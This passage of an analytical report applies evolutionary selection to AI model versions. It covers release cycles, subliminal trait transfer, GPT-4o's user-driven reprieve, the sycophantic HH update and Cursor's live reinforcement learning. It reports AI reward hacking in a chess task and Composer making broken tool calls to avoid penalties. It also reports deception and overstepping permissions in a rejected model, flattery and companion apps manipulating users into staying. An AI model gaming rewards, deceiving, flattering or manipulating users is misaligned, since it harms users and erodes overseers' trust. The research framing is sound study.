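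Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose a way to decide where looking is worthwhile. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for a regulator, and they would have assessors check a deployed system, including everything around the model, for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances on its own.
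- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or fine-tuned components persist and pass to later versions.
- It has sources of variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools.
- Something selects among the variants, whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion.
- It has access to an environment through browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or an institution's workflows.

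The second, third and fourth properties are close to Lewontin's conditions. The first and last affect whether people could lose control of the copying, and therefore how easily breeder selection could turn into ecosystem selection. Many systems have only the middle three, because a person does the copying. The list records whether a property is present, not its degree, so an agent that revises its prompt once a year would get the same marks as one that revises it hourly.

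Rana and Singh would make the release of high-impact systems conditional on fixed limits, including no unsupervised self-deployment, no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. They would also require developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states, tools, model merges and deployment settings. Researchers could use these records to trace which variant came from which, then compare the behaviour of parents and descendants to estimate heritability.

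## Model versions: release, succession and retirement

Developers do not publish lineage records of this kind for their commercial models, but they do publish release and retirement dates. Researchers have also measured in experiments how well some traits pass from one model to another. The dates can be used to calculate how quickly versions succeed one another, and the experiments can be used to estimate how much a successor may inherit.

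### One line from checkpoint to retirement

Anthropic made eight releases in its Claude Opus line of language models between May 2025 and September 2026. During training, a developer saves copies of a model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Before each release, Anthropic's researchers test several checkpoints, or several versions of the last stage of training, and the company chooses one. Variants compete most directly at this step, because researchers run the same tests on all the candidates and the company can discard the rest.

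After release, customers decide how much to use the model. A business that builds software on Opus names a version in its code and can keep using that version for as long as Anthropic runs it. Before retiring a version, Anthropic "deprecates" it by recommending a replacement and setting a retirement date at least 60 days ahead. Requests fail after that date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates on the services they operate, so a version can remain available longer on one service than on another.

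The release dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and the retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as they stood in early December 2026. The release dates for Opus 5 and 5.5 are inferred from the earliest date Anthropic gives for retiring each model, which for recent models is exactly one year after release.

| Model | Released | Days since previous release | Retirement |
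|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 15 June 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 5 August 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | Not before 16 April 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | Not before 28 May 2027 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | Not before 24 July 2027 |
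| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 | Not before 22 September 2027 |

The median interval between releases is 70 days. The three Opus models with a definite retirement date have service lives of 389, 365 and 424 days, so in December 2026 Anthropic was running six Opus models at once. Retirement seems to depend more on a model's age than on anything it does. Anthropic gave notice of retirement for Opus 4.5 one day before the first anniversary of its release, and for Sonnet 4.5, from a sister line, one day after. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the computing capacity for new ones. There are exceptions to the one-year pattern, such as Opus 3, which ran for about 22 months, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that passed its first anniversary in October 2026 without a notice.

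OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases models at a similar pace. It went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 259 days, with three main versions in between, an average of about 65 days per release. Its models stay available somewhat longer. As of November 2026, OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its API, the interface developers' software uses to call a model, on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release.

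Customers keep using a model long after another overtakes it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023. No model since has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A customer whose software works has little reason to change models every seven weeks, and developers keep overtaken models available for a year or more.

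Scores on Epoch's index rose with each release across the first six Opus models in the table, from 143.1 for Opus 4 to 158.3 for Opus 4.8, or about 3 points per release. Each model in a single line has one successor, so the whole rise falls under the Price equation's transmission term, and none of it comes from selection among released models. The transmission term here includes everything Anthropic's engineers did on purpose. Selection among unreleased candidates may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

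### What a successor can inherit

A developer may start training a successor from an exact copy of its predecessor's weights, in which case the successor keeps whatever the further training doesn't change. If the developer starts from random numbers instead, the successor inherits nothing through the weights. Version numbers don't reliably show which of these happened, because a company can give any number to a small update or a completely new model.

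Training data is a second route for heredity, though a weaker one than it looks. Most large developers train on much the same public web pages, and the resulting similarity doesn't count as heredity because all their models share it. Only data a developer keeps to itself, such as its users' conversations or examples from its contractors, preserves the distinctive traits of its models from one version to the next.

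A reward model can pass a trait to several generations of models, even when the trait is absent from the weights each successor starts with. It is a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and a developer uses its scores to train the main model. If it scores flattery slightly too high, every model trained against it learns to flatter, even one whose weights started as random numbers. Written rules work in a similar way, such as those in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company's models should behave. A written rule can persist through any number of versions, but a single edit can remove it, so its heritability depends on what the editors decide.

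Older models also help to make newer ones. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now write and filter training data, label preferences and judge answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This can pass on much of what the teacher does, including habits the developer never intended to copy.

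The least controlled route is text about earlier models. People post transcripts, complaints and tributes online, and developers later collect web pages to train new models. Rival developers may train on the same text, so one company's models can influence another's. A model that prompts people to write about it leaves more of this text, so a self-spreading variant could influence later models this way, but the strength of this influence is unknown.

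### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can inherit an unwanted trait from its teacher even after a developer removes every trace of it from the teacher's outputs. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of their study in 2026.

In the basic experiment, which Feng and colleagues repeat, researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then take a student model with the same base model as the teacher and fine-tune it on the remaining lists, without the instruction. After this training on numbers alone, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

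Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting point. The teacher is the base model with a small change. When the student adjusts its own copy of the base to produce the teacher's numbers, its weights move partly in the same direction, which also affects what it says about animals. A model with different weights need not move the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the original study the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which is from a different family.

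Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" sets how many independent directions of change are available. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model learned from a wolf-loving teacher under a standard opening instruction. It mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers under the same instruction but in only about 13% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

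Feng and colleagues think the pattern across ranks came from poorly chosen learning rates, which set the size of each training step. When they used the best rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. A larger number of distinct examples strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them. Large developers have a lot of data, so they get little protection from the fact that full fine-tuning failed to transfer the preference in small experiments.

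A shared base greatly helps transfer but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models whose full training history is public. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and in those runs the probability of the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the models shared their initial weights but had been trained on the data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When both the weights and the order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points.

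The result changed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than the single word the teacher picks. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Successful cases included Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, successive generations of one commercial line. But much of this transfer depended on the probabilities of the animals' names. Almost nothing passed between two Pythia models of different sizes when the researchers excluded those names. A developer that starts a new generation from random weights therefore prevents most of the hidden inheritance, unless it distils from the old model's probabilities.

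In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect inheritance between variants that share a base model. They looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. In two variants of OLMo-3, one tuned for ordinary instructions and one for long reasoning, each variant's direction also helped to predict text that the other produced when it had the trait. This effect was weaker for number lists than for ordinary text, and a direction from one model family did not help to predict text from another.

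Dubiński and colleagues tested whether traits more serious than a fondness for owls pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in every game of a chess task that it could win only by hacking. Its student attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency hacked in at most 7.3%.

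Dividing a student's shift from the original model by its teacher's shift gives a rough estimate of heritability. The chess teacher was 89.1 percentage points above the original model and its student was 47.4 points above it, so the estimate is 0.53. For a teacher trained to count letters, whose student saw only its answers to unrelated questions, the estimate is 0.24 with the usual kind of LoRA and 0.48 when the researchers limited LoRA to one part of the network. A single teacher and student cannot establish heritability in a population, and the researchers were looking for set-ups in which transfer would occur. But they had also filtered out everything visibly related to the trait, so a developer that reuses an older model's outputs without such filtering would presumably pass on more.

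### GPT-4o's return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model became known for its warm manner, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The training provider LPCentre credits the episode with making the company communicate better about later removals.

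At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced the second removal, with GPT-4o to leave ChatGPT on 13 February, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that this time it did. Developers could still use the model through the API, where two dated versions remain until 14 January 2027. OpenAI is due to shut them down then, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from them.

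The protest almost certainly extended GPT-4o's stay in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already removed the model, but restored it when users objected and kept it for another six months. During that time GPT-4o was a self-preserving variant, since its manner made people campaign to keep it. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a fault, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that it shaped their behaviour in ways that made it harder to retire.

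However, attachment did not give GPT-4o much more than those six months. OpenAI described o3 and GPT-4.5 as older models with limited usage, and both had far fewer admirers, but they stayed in ChatGPT longer, GPT-4.5 until 27 June 2026 and o3 until 26 August. Protest does not always work, either. Developers objected in 2025 when OpenAI set a July date for ending API access to the preview version of GPT-4.5, and VentureBeat reported that the company was going ahead. Attachment may even count against a model if the developer comes to see it as a sign of flattery or dependence, because the trait that makes users defend the model then also gives the developer a reason to retire it.

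It is harder to establish whether the successors inherited the trait. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, the designers carried the trait over deliberately, and a new model could acquire some of the old one's warmth without sharing its weights. A proper test would give GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the later models the same conversations and compare how warm and flattering they are. Even if GPT-5.1 was warmer than GPT-5, OpenAI still removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after release. Some users meanwhile tried to recreate GPT-4o's persona on other models, a form of copying that doesn't require the developer's help.

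### A candidate that OpenAI rejected

Users overrode OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o, but they had no part in its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release that model in October 2026, within ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, as a successor to GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, and it gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

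NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* summarises the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for the cancellation. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. But it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its assigned task and permissions, or for telling users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

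Boudry and Friederich expect this pattern from domestication. It is also a small illustration of correlated response. Persistence improved while obedience to limits got worse, as would happen if the two were linked and OpenAI had trained for persistence. One model is not enough to establish that they are linked, since the changes could have had separate causes.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI would keep the rejected model's base model and give it more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on the way to future GPT-6 models. NDTV Profit and Mediafax do not include this detail in their accounts of the decision, so it rests on the *Journal*'s reporting alone. By November 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as replacements for older models. This is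 consistent with the report but does not confirm it, because sharing a version number with Astra does not mean they started from the same weights as Astra.

If the report is right, the decision blocked the model's release as a product, but its descendants would still start with all of its weights. Their safety would then depend on whether the additional training removes the model's faults. OpenAI can check that for the faults it found, but any that its tests missed would pass to the next model unless the new training happened to change them.

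### Stored weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again in some form. It acknowledges that when models are retired, users lose models they value, researchers lose the means to compare old models with new ones, and there are risks to safety and possibly to the models' welfare. In *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Hong describes the interviews the company conducts with models before retiring them and counts eight Claude models retired in the twelve months to May 2026.

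A stored model resembles a seed in a seed bank. While stored, it has no users and leaves no descendants, so its fitness is zero in either sense. But the developer could later bring it back, resume training from it or use it as a teacher. Preservation exerts little selection if the developer stores models regardless of their behaviour. Selection would return if the developer revived only some of them, such as those with the most insistent admirers. Preservation may also make retirement easier to accept, which would weaken the advantage of models that people fight to keep.

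### Why selection is weak among a few lines

Differences in persistence can substantially change the makeup of a large population. Suppose 1,000 models have an agreeable manner and 1,000 don't. Each month, an agreeable model has a 10% chance of retirement, and each of the others has a 20% chance. After a year, about 1,000 × 0.9¹² ≈ 282 agreeable models and 1,000 × 0.8¹² ≈ 69 others remain. The even split has become roughly 80 to 20, although nobody has copied or altered any models.

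With only one model of each kind, the same risks produce a less predictable result. The agreeable model outlasts its rival 64% of the time, the rival lasts longer 29% of the time, and in the remaining cases both are retired in the same month. In two-thirds of cases, neither is still in use at the end of the year. Someone who saw only one such pair could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which trait helps.

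Population geneticists call such random change drift, and a standard formula shows how it compares with selection. In a population of N lines, one has an advantage r, meaning that others copy it r times as often as any rival. At each step somebody copies one line, and the copy replaces a line picked at random. The probability that the advantaged line eventually takes over is

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

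With a hundred lines and a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), the probability ρ that a trait starting in one line spreads to all of them is about 9%, nine times the 1% expected by chance. With five lines, ρ is 24%, only slightly more than the 20% expected by chance. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a trait would need a large advantage for selection among their lines to spread it reliably.

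The formula still assumes that lines are replaced one at a time and by chance, but companies choose which models to retire and often retire several at once. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3 and o3-pro for retirement on 11 December 2026. According to the forum post *Deprecation notice*, the company's reasons for retiring another batch were to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. When a company retires a whole group at once for reasons like these, differences in behaviour within the group don't affect which of its models survive.

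A deliberate decision can also undo in a day what selection has produced over several releases. An executive can cancel a launch, an editor can rewrite a behaviour rule, or a team can replace a reward model. These changes can make things better or worse, and competitors can all make the same mistake. But they don't depend on many generations of selection, which commercial versions have not yet had. At 70 days per release, the Opus line would need almost four years to go through the twenty generations over which deception multiplied in the example from Harris's model.

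### Readings for model versions

| Reading | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Developers do not publish how rejected candidates differ from released ones. At retirement, selection on behaviour appears weak, since the three Opus models with fixed dates last 365 to 424 days and Anthropic's notices track the calendar. | Unknown at release; estimated at retirement |
| Speed | A median of 70 days between Opus releases, and an average of 65 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Measured |
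| Heritability | 0.24 to 0.53 for traits that pass through unrelated data between models with a shared base; no figure for commercial successors | Estimated in experiments; unknown in deployment |
| Traits favoured | Staying within limits and reporting honestly, in OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra. Warmth kept GPT-4o, a self-preserving variant, in ChatGPT for about six more months. No known self-spreading variant. | Unknown beyond these two cases |

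## Live tests and training on user approval, engagement or revenue

Developers change a model many times between numbered versions, and they often decide which changes to keep based on users' reactions. A company can test several variants on live traffic and release whichever does best. It can also train the model on users' reactions, which shifts its weights towards answers they like. Companies that do this continuously complete a round of training in hours, compared with the 70 days between Opus releases.

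### How an A/B test chooses a variant

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on the users of a live product. The developer prepares two or more variants, such as the current model and a retrained one, and software assigns each user to one at random, so that apart from the variant the groups differ only by chance. The developer picks a metric, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up or the share of users who come back the next day. When the test ends, the developer compares the groups and normally gives everyone the variant with the better score.

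Live tests on large products can detect very small differences. Suppose half of all users return on a given day. With 10,000 users in each group, the gap between two equally good variants typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so a test could easily miss a real gain of one point. With a million users in each group, the gap varies by only 0.07 points, and a gain of 0.2 points can usually be detected. Luck therefore plays a much smaller part in a test on a million people than in which of a few rival model lines survives, where it matters a lot.

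OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company develops and tests model updates. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers try many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model. That candidate goes through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on sessions that staff call "vibe checks". If it still looks promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product.

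The winning model becomes the default, but the next model isn't necessarily built from it. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, which starts from a base model pre-trained on bulk text and turns it into an assistant. The next update may therefore start from the same base as the last, without the winner's weights. In that case, the company carries forward the recipe, meaning the training data, the reward signals and the importance it gives to each. The winner may also generate some of the example answers used to train its successors.

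### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few developers test many variants privately and choose which scores to publish. The researchers observed 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to the site about its treatment of Cohere's models. They disclose this, and the count does not depend on their view of the site.

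A rough calculation shows how far such a choice could move a trait that nobody was looking at. Assume that the 27 scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the developer picks the highest. On average, the best of 27 lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead is luck, so assume also that noise accounts for half the variance in the scores. The correlation between score and true performance is then √0.5, or about 0.71, and the winner's true performance is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Finally, take a trait such as chattiness and assume that it has a correlation of 0.2 with true performance and no connection with the noise. The winner's expected chattiness exceeds the average by

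2.0 × √0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28

standard deviations. This is the logic of correlated response, applied to the winner before anyone has made descendants from it. A shift of 0.28 is modest. The winner would be chattier than the average candidate about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the developer had picked at random. If the next round's candidates kept half the difference, they would start 0.14 standard deviations above the old average.

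The weakest assumption is that chattiness is unrelated to the noise. Voters may prefer chatty answers even when those answers are no better, in which case chattiness raises the score directly. If the correlation between chattiness and the score itself were 0.5, the winner would be one standard deviation chattier than average.

Testing more variants strengthens selection, but with diminishing returns. The best of three variants is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a shift of 0.12 under the original assumptions. Testing 27 variants, nine times as many, produces only about 2.4 times that shift. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on private variants, for example three per developer at a time. They also want the site to publish every score permanently, which would reveal how the losing variants performed but would not weaken the selection.

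It is unclear how much this kind of selection affects the models that people use. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer may release a different version from the one on the leaderboard. The votes and prompts can also affect later models when developers train on them. In a controlled experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

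### When users' reactions change the weights

Training on user feedback can produce new variants of a model, whereas an A/B test only chooses among variants that somebody has already made. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and users approve 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the plain ones. In each round, the developer collects the approved answers and trains the model to produce flattering and plain answers in the same proportions as that collection. The ratio of flattering to plain answers then grows by a factor of 1.2 (60/50) per round. If the approval rates don't change, flattering answers make up about 41% of the total after ten rounds and 81% after twenty.

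Training on user approval meets Lewontin's three conditions within a single model. The model's answers vary, users' approval determines which ones the developer copies into the training data, and the weights carry the result into the next round. In a population of whole models, the same change would fall under the transmission term of the Price equation. Training produces a more flattering model, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a candidate that happens to flatter more.

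The best-documented commercial examples come from Cursor, a code editor whose maker trains some of its own models. The figures are the company's own. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

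0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by showing suggestions only when p is above 25%. To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, and its gradient ∇J is the direction to change the weights to increase J. This makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative reward less likely. The formula only works with actions from the current weights, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can calculate the next. According to Jain, the cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

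The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Training on live reactions therefore doesn't have to produce a model that takes up more of users' attention. In this case the penalty for rejected suggestions prevented that, because a reward for acceptances alone would have favoured showing a suggestion at every opportunity.

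Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company turns billions of tokens of user interaction into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for obvious deterioration, and releases the result. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error.

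Twenty rounds at this pace take about four days, compared with almost four years for the Opus line. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one live update changes a model much less than a new release does. The signal is also very noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make any progress.

Such a loop can favour habits by accident, and Composer developed two. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This second habit would have sharply reduced edits if Cursor had not noticed it and changed the reward. Both habits spread because they kept failures out of the training signal. This helped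 them persist in the weights, but it did nothing to keep Composer itself in use, and an agent that avoids hard work would probably lose customers.

Changes from live training may be lost when the model is replaced. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 from the open model Kimi K2.5, the same checkpoint it used for Composer 2, and that it is training a much larger successor from scratch. Neither model would directly inherit any changes that users' reactions had made to Composer 2's weights. Those reactions could still influence the new models through saved interactions and the reward rules.

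Other developers can combine this kind of training with an A/B test. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reimplementation of Cursor's loop, which updates a coding model from accepted and rejected suggestions. The developer then compares the old and new models' acceptance rates and deploys the new model if its rate is higher.

### HH, the update that users preferred

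OpenAI used both methods on GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. It already trained the model on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For the April update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

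OpenAI hasn't published the size of HH's lead. If "a handful" means five candidates with normally distributed scores, the best would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, including any part of the lead due to luck.

HH also had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt "off". It was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed its testers' impressions against the good results from users and decided to release the update.

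The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI reports that by Sunday it considered the behaviour unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's prompt. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, on 2 May, said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes included the new ratings signal, fresher data and changes to the use of memory. The *Times* reports that teams inside the company blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. These accounts are consistent, but OpenAI called its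 explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so it is still unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data.

It is clearer why the A/B test failed to catch the problem. The training had shifted the model towards answers that users approve of, and the test then measured user approval, so a bias in users' ratings could pass through both stages unnoticed. The company overruled the vibe check, which was useful because it measured something other than user approval.

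HH was a self-preserving variant during the test because the way it responded to users helped get it released. After OpenAI made it available to everyone, the same behaviour led the company to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI replaced it by going back to GG, a version from late March that was also flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Keeping GG for those abilities also kept its flattery, because both came from the same weights.

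The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot establish how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway, or how much a particular version contributed, but they do suggest that an average satisfaction score can miss such crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. The newspaper calculated that this would be 560,000 people, but such a small share would barely affect an A/B test's result.

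After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. Behaviour problems could now block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to base its training more on long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, released in August, was less flattering and better at recognising users in distress.

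Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had made it easier to reject a flattering model, but it was still pursuing the kind of metric on which HH had won. Harris's model suggests that this combination would favour forms of flattery that the new tests don't measure.

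### Engagement as the goal

OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and that it watches whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Companies that sell artificial companions have a more direct interest in the time people spend talking, since they earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extras. Chai, a companion app, ran an early live experiment and published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its researchers and their co-workers trained a small scoring model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

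The researchers compared a chatbot that used a scoring model with the same chatbot without one, in groups of about 10,000 users. The best version lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. They also tried different goals for the scoring model and followed new users for thirty days.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
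| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The goal that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest users a month later. Selecting for long conversations can thus favour different traits from selecting for continued use of an app. The paper reports only relative changes, not the underlying rates, so a 30% increase could mean that 13% of users remained instead of 10%.

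The chatbot's own weights never changed, so only the scoring model retained information about which replies did well. Training the scoring model on ten times as much data raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points. The researchers hoped eventually to retrain the chatbot and the scoring model in turn on new conversations, which would carry that information into the chatbot's weights as well.

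De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. On the five commercial apps, 374 of 1,000 replies contained an emotional tactic for keeping the user there, such as "You're leaving already?" or a hint at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing. None of its 200 replies used such a tactic.

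The audit recorded what the apps said but did not establish why. Selection for engagement could explain the behaviour, but companies could also have written it into their prompts, or the models could have learned it from fiction. Chai does not easily fit the simplest version of the engagement explanation, because it had published a method for training on engagement yet had the lowest rate of the five.

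To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity accounted for much of this effect. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time with any of the tactics. In a second experiment, hinting that there was more to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

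A further experiment suggests that only some of these tactics would help an app keep its users. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one farewell each and asked whether they would consider giving up the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was about the same for a neutral reply (46) and the hint about something left to say (43). It was 70 when the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for the user, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. All three tactics prolong the session, but pleading and coercion may also drive users away, which the hint does not obviously do. The participants were judging an imaginary app, and people who have chosen a possessive character may feel differently.

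If companies had been selecting carefully for long-term use, we would expect the hint to dominate the manipulative replies. In the audit, it made up about 16% of them, while pleading and coercion together made up about 34%. Either the companies have not been selecting very precisely for long-term use, or they have been judging success by session length.

### Thumbs-up and sales in simulated markets

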